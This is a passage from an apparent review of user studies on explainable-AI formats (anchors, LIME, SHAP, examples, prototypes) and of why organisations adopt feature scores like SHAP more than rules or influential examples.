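An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test whether it does by giving people explanations and then a task, such as predicting a model's output, spotting its mistakes, making decisions with its help, or judging whether it is fair. Results from one task often don't carry over to another. Even two well-known experiments in which people predicted a model's output seem to contradict each other.

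### Predicting the model's output

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions, without explanations, and then predicted its output for ten new people from the income or rearrest data. The student then saw one explanation and predicted ten more cases, and after a second explanation predicted another ten. Students who saw LIME's weights for one data set saw anchors for the other. The researchers told students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

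With a single anchor, the students' answers were right 100% of the time on the income data and 97.8% on the rearrest data. On a system that answers questions about photographs, they were right 93.0% of the time for one picture and 98.9% for another. With a single LIME explanation, their accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, and for the first picture it was lower than the 61.5% they scored with no explanation. Anchors also saved time. On the income data, students took 13.0 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. Part of this saving may come from the "I don't know" answers, since a reader can quickly see that a rule does not apply.

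The students with anchors also answered far fewer questions. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published averages, estimate what share of all cases the students would have got right if they had replaced every "I don't know" with a coin flip.

| Data and number of explanations | Right when answering: LIME | Right when answering: anchors | Share answered: LIME | Share answered: anchors | Right with coin flips: LIME | Right with coin flips: anchors |
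| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 81% | 73% |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 77% | 62% |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 64% | 71% |

If coin flips fill in the cases students left unanswered, each format scores higher in two comparisons. The advantage of anchors in this experiment was therefore that students knew when not to answer, and a test that requires an answer to every case removes that advantage. The figures are also unstable. If the students were split evenly, each percentage for the share answered is based on about 130 cases, and the 97.8% for one rearrest anchor is based on only about 32 answers.

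In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how much explanations improve people's ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They call a model simulatable if a person can do this. They trained 32 undergraduates, who took 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and the income data. The students had to give an answer every time.

In half of the experiment, the students predicted the model's output for new inputs. They studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for up to 32 other cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same cases again. In the other half, the students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

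Hase and Bansal also chose the cases so that the model was wrong half the time. Their income model was right for about 83% of people in ordinary test data, so a student who knew everyone's true income could correctly predict the model's answers about 83% of the time without understanding it. In the balanced test, the same student would score 50%.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The "path to the opposite prediction" is a series of small edits that eventually reverses the model's output. The two columns for types of data and the two for types of input split the same responses in different ways.

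| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | New inputs | Altered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to the opposite prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and prototypes on altered inputs (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result, so both need repeating. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains, although it should have helped all the groups.

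The table does not show that LIME beats anchors. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on the income data is about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about −4 to 14 points for anchors, so the two overlap heavily. Hase and Bansal would have needed about three times as many responses to distinguish a true gain of 5 points from zero.

### Why the two experiments disagree

One of the film reviews shows how requiring an answer can make an anchor less useful. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, so the rule no longer applied, and the model's prediction switched to negative. Students in the 2018 experiment could have answered "I don't know", which is the correct response when an anchor doesn't apply, but students in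 the 2020 experiment had to guess. LIME was no more useful, because it gave tiny weights to the words that changed. After the students saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues' students also had less to remember, since they had only one or two explanations to apply. In Hase and Bansal's test on new inputs, students read 16 explanations and could not look back at them while predicting. Some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Hase and Bansal also didn't use submodular pick to choose anchors with wide coverage, because two of their other formats had nothing equivalent.

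Nobody has run one experiment under both test procedures, so how much each difference matters is unknown. But the coin-flip calculation suggests that the forced answers alone could account for most of the disagreement. Which test is more relevant depends on the user. A loan officer who can pass an unclear case to a colleague benefits from knowing when a rule doesn't apply. An auditor who has to estimate how the model treats every group of applicants needs an explanation that covers them all.

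The gain from prototypes is hard to attribute to the examples alone. Hase and Bansal's prototypes came from a separate network that classifies an input by its closest prototype, so those students were predicting the outputs of a different model from the one LIME and anchors explained. The students also saw scores for how important each feature was to the match. In one successful case, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The prototype was another review that called a film not great but acceptable, and the scores marked "but" and "funny" as important. With LIME or the prototype, five of six responses then correctly predicted the model's output for an altered version, compared with three of six before.

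### Naming the reason for a decision

People can also show that they understand a decision by naming the factor that settled it. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) used this task in *Evaluating XAI* to compare rules directly with examples. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and used a system that advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. A third saw rules, a third saw examples and a third saw no explanation.

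A rule might be that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The matching example would be a similar day when a lower dose was right, and a much hotter day when a normal dose was right. After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it.

People who had seen rules named the decisive factor correctly much more often than the other two groups (p < 0.001). Examples were no better than no explanation. Neither format significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice. This is disappointing for rules, because the system was unusually easy to describe. It used six simple conditions, such as whether the person had slept less than six hours, and the rules stated its thresholds exactly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest the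 reason is that each explanation covered a single decision and did not describe the system's overall logic. The study also had only about 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

Anchors did poorly in a larger experiment with a similar aim. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. One study compared existing tools by showing each of 438 participants one type of explanation for seven loan decisions. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The researchers asked participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. They also asked about bias and trust.

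| Explanation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Anchors had the lowest comprehension score of the six tools. However, most of the points came from questions that feature scores answer directly. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 33.5 came from identifying the most important feature and the direction in which each feature pushed the output. LIME and SHAP display this information, while an anchor shows neither the size nor the direction of a feature's effect. The other tool that leaves people to infer these plots how the output changes as one feature varies. It scored 23.9, almost as low as anchors.

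In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues added the missing numbers to those plots, and comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. The low score for anchors is therefore good evidence that lay readers can't work out the importance of each feature from a rule. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can use a rule for its actual purpose, which is to show when the decision will stay the same.

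### Judging whether a model is fair

The biased model in Kaufman and colleagues' study recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data. People who saw anchors perceived less bias and trusted the model more than people who saw LIME or SHAP. One plausible reason is that an anchor leaves out every feature it doesn't need. If a woman's education and working hours are enough for a refusal, the rule won't mention her sex, even if the model counts it against other women.

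The way a tool displays an explanation can matter as much as the kind of explanation. The two SHAP plots show the same numbers, but their scores for perceived bias differ by 2.4 points, while the scores for the waterfall plot and anchors differ by only 0.7. Someone who switched from anchors to SHAP to expose bias might therefore gain little if they used the waterfall plot.

Participants who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), which Kaufman and colleagues attributed to participants noticing the bias. Other participants, who saw a model trained to treat men and women alike, perceived less bias and trusted the model more. Trust is therefore a misleading measure of how good an explanation is, because people should trust a biased model less when they understand it.

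These judgements depended only partly on the model's behaviour. Some participants considered even the fair model discriminatory because its listed inputs included sex and age. A display that names every feature can raise this suspicion whether or not the model discriminates.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

For photographs, the usual feature score is a heatmap, which marks the parts of the picture that mattered most to the prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with examples by asking 320 lay users whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the pictures, and the researchers had slightly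 altered half of those to fool it.

Participants worked with either ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object, or a harder set of 120 dog breeds. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation make heatmaps that explain the classifier. The researchers also included a heatmap that marked the most noticeable object in the picture without using the classifier.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
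| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the heatmap that ignored the classifier. The three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. If a heatmap unrelated to the classifier works as well as one that explains it, the explanation is probably adding little.

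On dog breeds, people did significantly worse when shown the similar images than when shown the confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that lay users know everyday objects much better than dog breeds. The choice of images may also have misled people. The three examples always came from the breed the classifier had predicted, so a mislabelled dog appeared next to three similar dogs of the wrong breed. A person who can't tell the breeds apart could easily take the resemblance as confirmation of the prediction.

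Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in the full data set. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps were up to 88.8% accurate, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and 80.8% for an automatic cutoff on the confidence. On dog breeds, the automatic cutoff was more accurate than the people, at 81.1% compared with 76.5%. The same heatmaps can therefore seem helpful or useless depending on how often the test includes unusual errors.

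Examples may work better when the display shows which parts match. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) introduced a way to mark regions of a picture and link them to similar regions in training images. In its user study, these displays gave people a more appropriate sense of whether an ambiguous classification was correct, but the same examples without the marks did not. This supports a familiar complaint about prototype networks, that people can misjudge why a model treats two pictures as similar. The successful format also combined an example with something close to a feature score.

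### Making decisions with the model's help

A doctor or loan officer usually has to decide what to do, and may never need to predict the model's output. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this kind of decision with 45 new participants and an insulin system that was right only two thirds of the time. Some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it raised the dose when the temperature was above 31 degrees, but the correct threshold was 26. Participants practised on 18 cases and learned after each one whether their decision had been correct, so they could discover where the system went wrong.

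Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) and marginal for rules (p = 0.049), and the two formats did not differ significantly. Neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The researchers had expected only the examples to persuade people, because they thought rules would be too dry.

Cau and Spano (2025) came closest to comparing the formats directly in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They paid 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: an anchor, SHAP scores, the three most similar past applications,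 or three counterfactuals (changed versions of the application that would get the opposite decision). The model predicted five of the eight applications correctly.

Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP scores would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the data did not support this. The results for SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) suggested better decisions, but neither met the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. There was no such suggestion for anchors or similar applications. Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but they base this on later, exploratory analysis. People also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP scores.

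The model's stated confidence had a much larger effect. High confidence multiplied the odds that a person would agree with the model by about 3.4. For a bank that wants its staff to use a model well, an accurate confidence figure may matter more than the choice of explanation.

The participants' comments suggest why the anchors didn't help. Twelve people found them useful and easy to follow, but another twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. An anchor shows that the model will almost always refuse people like this applicant. It gives a loan officer no reason to believe that the refusal is correct, which was the question in this experiment. Ten people also wanted to know where the SHAP scores came from, and eleven felt that the similar applications lacked detail or were hard to trust fully.

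*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) concluded that examples supported decisions better than feature scores. According to Cau and Spano's summary, people who saw examples in its income prediction task were more accurate than people without AI help when the model was right. When the model was wrong, feature scores tended to make people rely on it too much. Participants said that examples made them think more independently but took more time and effort. Several wanted to change an applicant's details themselves and see whether the prediction changed.

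An earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and others found nearly the reverse: when the model was confident but wrong, people relied on it more if they saw examples than if they saw rules or feature scores. So there is no consistent evidence that any one format protects people from a model's mistakes. The answer probably depends on how much the user knows about the subject and on what the examples show. For example, seeing three similar borrowers who all repaid makes a prediction of repayment persuasive, even if the model has missed something unusual about the new applicant.

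The task can change which format people trust more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment that compared real decisions with proxy tasks, which are simplified substitutes. People trusted rules more than examples when making real decisions, but trusted examples more in the proxy tasks. Both formats improved people's performance when they worked with the AI, and neither was significantly better than the other.

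*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports a trial in which people used forecasts of how business processes would turn out. Rules did not significantly change how often people agreed with the forecasts or how confident they were in their decisions. Counterfactuals did not significantly change agreement either, but they improved performance on the task. They were less satisfying and less simple to use, while rules did reasonably well on both measures.

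### Preferences and ratings

A much easier method is to ask people which explanation they prefer. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Can I Explain This to You?* with 455 people recruited online. Each question showed a prediction with two explanations, and the participant chose the better one. They collected 4,970 usable answers about pictures, tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings. The example-based explanations showed the training items that the network represented most similarly to the input.

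| Explanation | Pictures | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchors | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

The percentages show how often people chose a method when it was one of the two offered. People strongly preferred examples except for text, where the nearest tweets often seemed unrelated to the tweet being explained and LIME's coloured words were easy to read. Anchors came last for text. The word "with" was the anchor for "positive" in one tweet about cooking with a family member.

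People may dislike an explanation because it exposes a fault in the model. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the sky in a picture of an aeroplane, when a person might prefer to see the aeroplane highlighted. If the network relies on the sky, the heatmap is more informative, even though it is less appealing. Explaining the prediction with a similar picture of another aeroplane would look more sensible but hide the problem.

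Cai and colleagues found a related pattern in 2019 among 1,150 people who used an online game in which a computer guesses what they are drawing. According to *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, people who saw similar drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparison drawings from other categories did not always improve these impressions, because they could expose the system's limitations. The experiment measured people's impressions of the system, and a more favorable impression isn't necessarily more accurate.

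Researchers who have compared people's opinions of explanations with their performance have found little connection. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. An increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, which is consistent with no relationship. The combination of all four formats had some of the highest ratings but no clear benefit. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice was −0.007.

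Kaufman and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.33 between perceived and measured comprehension. People have some sense of what they understand, but their ratings are too weak a guide to choose between formats. For the same reason, the poll in Ribeiro and colleagues' study is only weak evidence for anchors, even though 21 of the 26 students preferred them. The two students who expected to be more precise with LIME were more precise with anchors.

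### Which format suits which user

Rules have their best support among people with some technical training who want to know when they can safely predict a model's output. But this support comes mainly from one small experiment by the inventors of anchors, and it disappears when people have to answer every question. Another small experiment found that rules help lay people name the factor behind a decision, and the effect was large. LIME and SHAP are clearly better for showing how much each feature mattered, and Kaufman and colleagues' sample is large enough to make this fairly firm.

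Examples help people check a model's answer when they know the subject well enough to judge the resemblance, as with everyday objects in photographs, but can do harm when they don't, as with dog breeds. This contrast comes from one large study of images, and results for tabular data are mixed. A bank could reasonably show similar past cases to an experienced loan officer, but should be more careful about showing them to an applicant, who can't tell whether the bank's idea of "similar" is sensible.

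None of these experiments showed people a list of influential training examples. Jeyakumar and colleagues classed influence functions as a way to explain by example, but the examples they tested were nearest neighbours. Their results may not apply to influential examples, which need not resemble the input and may even be mislabelled. Such examples might help a developer looking for faulty data but confuse a loan applicant.

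## Why feature scores were used more

Organisations have used feature scores far more than rules, prototypes or influential training examples, although experiments with users have not shown that feature scores are the best format overall. Several explanations are plausible, but most apply to only one of the other three formats.

### How large the gap is

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account of how explanations are used in practice. It draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The rest described how explanations were used at their organisations, of which there were about twenty. Most of these organisations were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field.

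Feature scores were by far the most common format, and Shapley values were the most common kind of score. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use. Six are feature scores, one is a counterfactual method and one searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Nobody they interviewed had deployed a global explanation, and they count prototypes of a model's outputs as global. Rules don't appear at all, perhaps partly because the interviewers suggested features, samples, counterfactuals and natural language as the types of explanation.

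A larger survey four years later had similar results. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, three quarters of which were using AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks the features overall, and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so some may have used rules or examples alongside the scores.

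SHAP was also the most common method in reviews of published research. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 papers and the heatmap method GradCAM in seven. At least five used examples, in the form of prototypes and criticisms. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched the Scopus database and found 56 papers that used explanation methods to form new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of them used SHAP. That share is probably too high, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms.

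The largest gap is in software downloads. DepScope, a site that tracks open-source packages, shows more than three million downloads of *shap* a week in spring 2026. The table also gives the site's figures for *lime*, *alibi*, *aix360* and *anchor-exp*.

| Package | Methods | Downloads a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shap | SHAP | 3,339,497 |
| lime | LIME | 110,140 |
| alibi | Anchors, counterfactuals and others | 5,952 |
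| aix360 | Prototypes and others | 385 |
| anchor-exp | Anchors, in their inventors' own version | 213 |

Software for influence functions is at the bottom of this range. The package *pytorch-influence-functions*, which implements Koh and Liang's method, is downloaded about 400 times a month, according to ecosyste.ms. This figure misses some use because researchers often copy code from a paper's repository.

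Download counts are a poor measure of how many people choose a method. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the Python community's guide, describes them as highly inaccurate. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and many downloads happen only because another program needs the package. The *Package Usage* page of code.gouv.fr, a French government service, lists 298 other packages that depend on shap and 64 that depend on lime. Still, shap has about 560 times as many downloads as alibi, and only an extraordinary amount of automatic downloading could produce that ratio if the methods were equally popular.

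### Explanations for engineers

In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to check a model before release. The next largest group was domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Advocates often promote explanations as a way to make decisions transparent to a different group, the people affected by them.

A firm called Organization A explains credit models for financial institutions. A lender's data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then review its Shapley values to check whether the model relies on the same features a person would. Loan officers can see the scores, and customer support staff can convert them into statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants did not see the scores at the time of the interviews.

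A list of scores suits this kind of review because analysts already have expectations about each feature. An engineer can quickly see that postcode has a larger score than income and ask why. An anchor would show whether postcode was part of one set of conditions sufficient for the prediction, but the engineer would need to read many anchors to judge how much the model relied on postcode.

The data scientists who had no explanation tools also described their problems in terms of features. One had sixty features and wondered whether five would be enough. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted since training, and wanted to know which drifting features had much effect on the model. Feature scores answer these questions almost directly. But some data scientists also wanted to know what further data to collect, and influential training examples would be more useful for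 that.

Organization A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations often conflicted with human intuition. Many of the organisations treated the judgement of domain experts as the correct answer when assessing an explanation. This is risky because, if a model has learned to rely on something irrelevant, an accurate explanation should look wrong to an expert. An organisation that discards such explanations will miss the fault.

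### The strongest case for scores

Feature scores explain every prediction in the same format. If a bank has 10,000 applications with 20 features each, SHAP produces a table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns, which staff can sort, plot and compare with last month's. Anchors rules would differ in length and conditions between applications, and lists of influential loans would contain different records for each applicant.

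Scores in this form are easy to combine into an explanation of the whole model. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) lists this as an advantage of SHAP over LIME, which explains only individual predictions, with one plot for each. The usual method is to average the absolute values of each feature's scores. The small loan model, which approves anyone with a high income and either no past default or a guarantor, shows how this works. The table gives the Shapley scores for all eight kinds of applicant, in twenty-fourths.

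| Applicant | Income | Past default or none | Guarantor or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income, no default, guarantor | +11 | +2 | +2 |
| High income, no default, no guarantor | +10 | +7 | −2 |
| High income, default, guarantor | +10 | −2 | +7 |
| High income, default, no guarantor | +5 | −7 | −7 |
| Low income, no default, guarantor | −11 | +1 | +1 |
| Low income, no default, no guarantor | −10 | +2 | −1 |
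| Low income, default, guarantor | −10 | −1 | +2 |
| Low income, default, no guarantor | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Average size | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Income matters three times as much as each of the other two features. That is a fair summary of a model in which income is essential and the other two can replace each other, though it doesn't show that they can, which a short list of rules would make obvious. But a model with 200 features might need hundreds of rules, while its average scores would still fit in one chart.

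Averaging works less well for images than for tables because the same pixel may show a mouth in one image and a window in the next, while a column in a table of loans always means the same thing. Organization B in the interviews builds models that detect drivers' facial expressions in video. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector relied on the mouth area. They could study one video this way, but they found no useful way to combine the heatmaps of 100 million frames.

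Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only feature scores that satisfy a certain set of conditions, called axioms. Sarpong and Commey point out that an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every data set and model. By contrast, the precision of an anchor has to be estimated for each rule, and the accuracy of an influence score varies from one network to another. A bank analyst who has to defend a choice of method to an auditor can cite the axioms.

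Organisations seem to have used completeness more than any other axiom. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and it was the criterion for judging the explanations in three of Bhatt and colleagues' eight examples. Exact Shapley values satisfy completeness by definition, so checking for it can reveal a software error or a poor approximation, but it can't show that loan officers learn anything useful from the scores. Rules and examples don't produce numbers that could add up to the prediction, so they can't be checked this way.

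Finally, the bank can give applicants their scores without showing them anyone else's data. The calculation needs averages from a sample of other applicants, but the bank doesn't have to share that sample.

### The insurer's drivers

More than half of the roughly twenty organisations favoured influence functions over other methods for tracing a prediction to training data, but only one had deployed them.

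Organization F used influential training examples to explain insurance risk models. It wanted to identify the past drivers who had most influenced the prediction for a given customer, and to tell customers how it priced drivers similar to them. The first obstacle was that the Hessian calculations took too long to give customers an answer while they waited.

The answers were also unhelpful. Many of the influential drivers were outliers, with records so unusual that they affected everyone's predictions. A customer who wanted to see comparable drivers would instead have seen people unlike any other driver. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that influence functions might be more useful for finding outliers than for explaining decisions to end users.

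Barshan and colleagues tried to solve the insurer's second problem in 2020. But the insurer also wanted to find similar drivers, which influence functions were not designed to do, since an influential example need not be similar. A nearest-neighbour search would have been faster and closer to what the insurer planned to tell its customers, although it would not have shown which records had shaped the model.

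This is a single case, known from an interview, and other organisations may have had different reasons for not deploying the method. It is still the best direct evidence of why influential examples failed in practice, because the insurer had the data, chose the method and tried to make it work.

### Computing time

There is good evidence that computation time was a barrier to using influence functions. The insurer's experience is one example, and Bhatt and colleagues name the difficulty of computing influential data points quickly as a general obstacle to showing users explanations in real time.

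Computing time is a weak explanation for why rules and prototypes were used less. The anchors algorithm, which finds rules, is slow only when the model itself is slow, and a bank needs to select its prototypes only once for each data set. Feature scores could also be slow to compute, since the time needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, but researchers found approximations that people were willing to accept.

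The type of model probably mattered too. In the Bank of England's survey, gradient-boosted trees were the most common type and made up 32% of all uses of AI, compared with 10% for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. By 2020, Lundberg and colleagues had published a fast, exact way to calculate Shapley values for trees. Standard influence functions need a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which a tree's yes-or-no questions don't provide. Researchers have adapted the method to trees, but a bank that wanted a standard tool for its most common kind of model would have found SHAP first. The survey shows which models firms use, but it is an inference that this steered them towards SHAP.

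### Access to the model and its data

Many companies can't compute influence scores because they don't have the training data or the model's gradients. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of access as common in business. A company sends text to a model through a governed service or another firm's interface and receives only the output, so its staff have to explain the model by querying it.

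Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday used the simplest possible feature score for this. They removed each word in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell, which takes n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n words. The Bank of England's figures suggest that this position is becoming more common, since other companies supplied a third of the AI applications that firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022.

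Lack of access is therefore a good explanation for why a customer of such a service would not use influential examples. It doesn't explain why anchors were neglected, since they also need only queries. It also doesn't explain what Bhatt and colleagues found, because most of the people who used explanations in their study were engineers who trained models themselves and presumably had both the data and the gradients.

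### Privacy

An explanation that shows training examples may reveal facts about the people in them. If a bank justified refusing a loan by showing the applicant an old unpaid loan, it would disclose another customer's finances. Removing that customer's name might not hide their identity if the record was unusual.

*Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that an attacker who collects explanations made of influential training records can reconstruct significant parts of the training set. An attacker who saw only feature scores could still tell whether a person's record was in the training data, about as well as the best existing attacks that used the model's predictions. But this is a smaller breach than seeing the record itself. People from minorities and other unusual cases were the most exposed, which is a problem for influence functions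 because they often return unusual records.

Influential examples pose a greater privacy risk than feature scores, but the evidence that this risk kept organisations from using them is weaker. Three organisations in the interviews raised privacy concerns about explanations in general. Privacy also can't explain why engineers so rarely used influential examples inside their own companies, where they were already working with the records.

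The same concern applies to prototypes because they are also real examples. A developer can avoid it when the examples are photographs of birds or public web pages, but a hospital or a bank would need consent, heavy editing or artificial records.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law comes close to requiring a list of features when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

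The commentary also describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons. One method is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a system that adds up points, that difference equals the factor's Shapley value if both are calculated against the same applicants. Lenders were therefore using a kind of feature score to explain refusals long before SHAP, which extended the same idea to models that don't add up points.

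The other formats fit the requirement less well. In the small loan model, an applicant with a low income, a past default and no guarantor has the scores −5, −2 and −2, which give a lender a ranked list of three reasons. The anchor is "low income", which is a specific reason but leaves out the default. A prototype or an old loan isn't a reason in this sense, because it doesn't name anything about the applicant.

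It is harder to show that the law caused the difference in use. One company told Bhatt and colleagues that it needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, which suggests that the law played a part. Financial firms also have to audit their models internally, and the interviewees mentioned US Federal Reserve guidance that calls for such reviews. But the British firms in the Bank of England's survey also favour feature scores, and the American rule doesn't govern most of their lending. Scientists looking for new hypotheses favour them too, and they don't have to justify refusals to anybody. The law is probably a strong reason for using feature scores in American lending and a weak one elsewhere. Europe's data protection law, which Bhatt and colleagues cite, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but doesn't prescribe a format.

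### Doubts about quality

Organisations had good reasons to be cautious about anchors, which often have exceptions, and influence scores, which often disagree with retraining. But feature scores have equally serious faults, so this caution does not explain well why feature scores were used more. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six scoring methods on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction, the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also report that small, deliberate manipulations can change the scores almost arbitrarily while hardly changing the prediction.

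Zhang and colleagues measured how easily ordinary edits change an explanation. They deleted, swapped or reordered some of the words or letters in a text, or reworded it, and checked whether the same word still had the highest score. The top-scoring word changed in 47% of cases for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and in 8% for the largest model they tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. On a small sample with BERT, it changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with their own method.

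Users have also had trouble with feature scores. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a project that added SHAP and LIME to a tool for cybersecurity analysts. The tool highlighted the words in a program that had led a classifier to its answer, and the analysts struggled to understand the highlights. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes how 112 clinicians and developers evaluated a system that displayed SHAP values as factors in a patient's risk. The developers cared most about understanding the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made medical sense, and it was hard to meet both needs with the same display.

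None of this stopped SHAP from spreading, so doubts about quality alone can't explain why the other formats didn't. Their faults may be easier to see. The insurer quickly noticed that it was getting the same odd drivers for every customer. An analyst who looks at one set of Shapley values has nothing to compare them with and sees a tidy chart that adds up to the right total. This is speculation, but it fits how organisations judged explanations, by completeness and agreement with expert intuition.

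There is also little sign that users reject rules. In tests of *ProfileXAI* (2025), a system that can explain a prediction with SHAP, LIME or anchors, SHAP had the highest satisfaction ratings, 3.9 and 4.1 on two data sets. LIME was about 0.2 lower, and anchors were less than 0.1 below LIME. Anchors usually produced the shortest explanations. The difference of about 0.3 points between SHAP and anchors is far too small to explain a gap of several hundred to one in downloads.

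### The head start, and whether there was one

LIME and SHAP appeared at about the same time as the alternatives. Kim and colleagues published MMD-critic, a prototype method, in 2016, the same year as LIME, so timing does not explain why LIME was used more than prototypes. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to machine learning in 2017, the same year as SHAP, and anchors followed in 2018.

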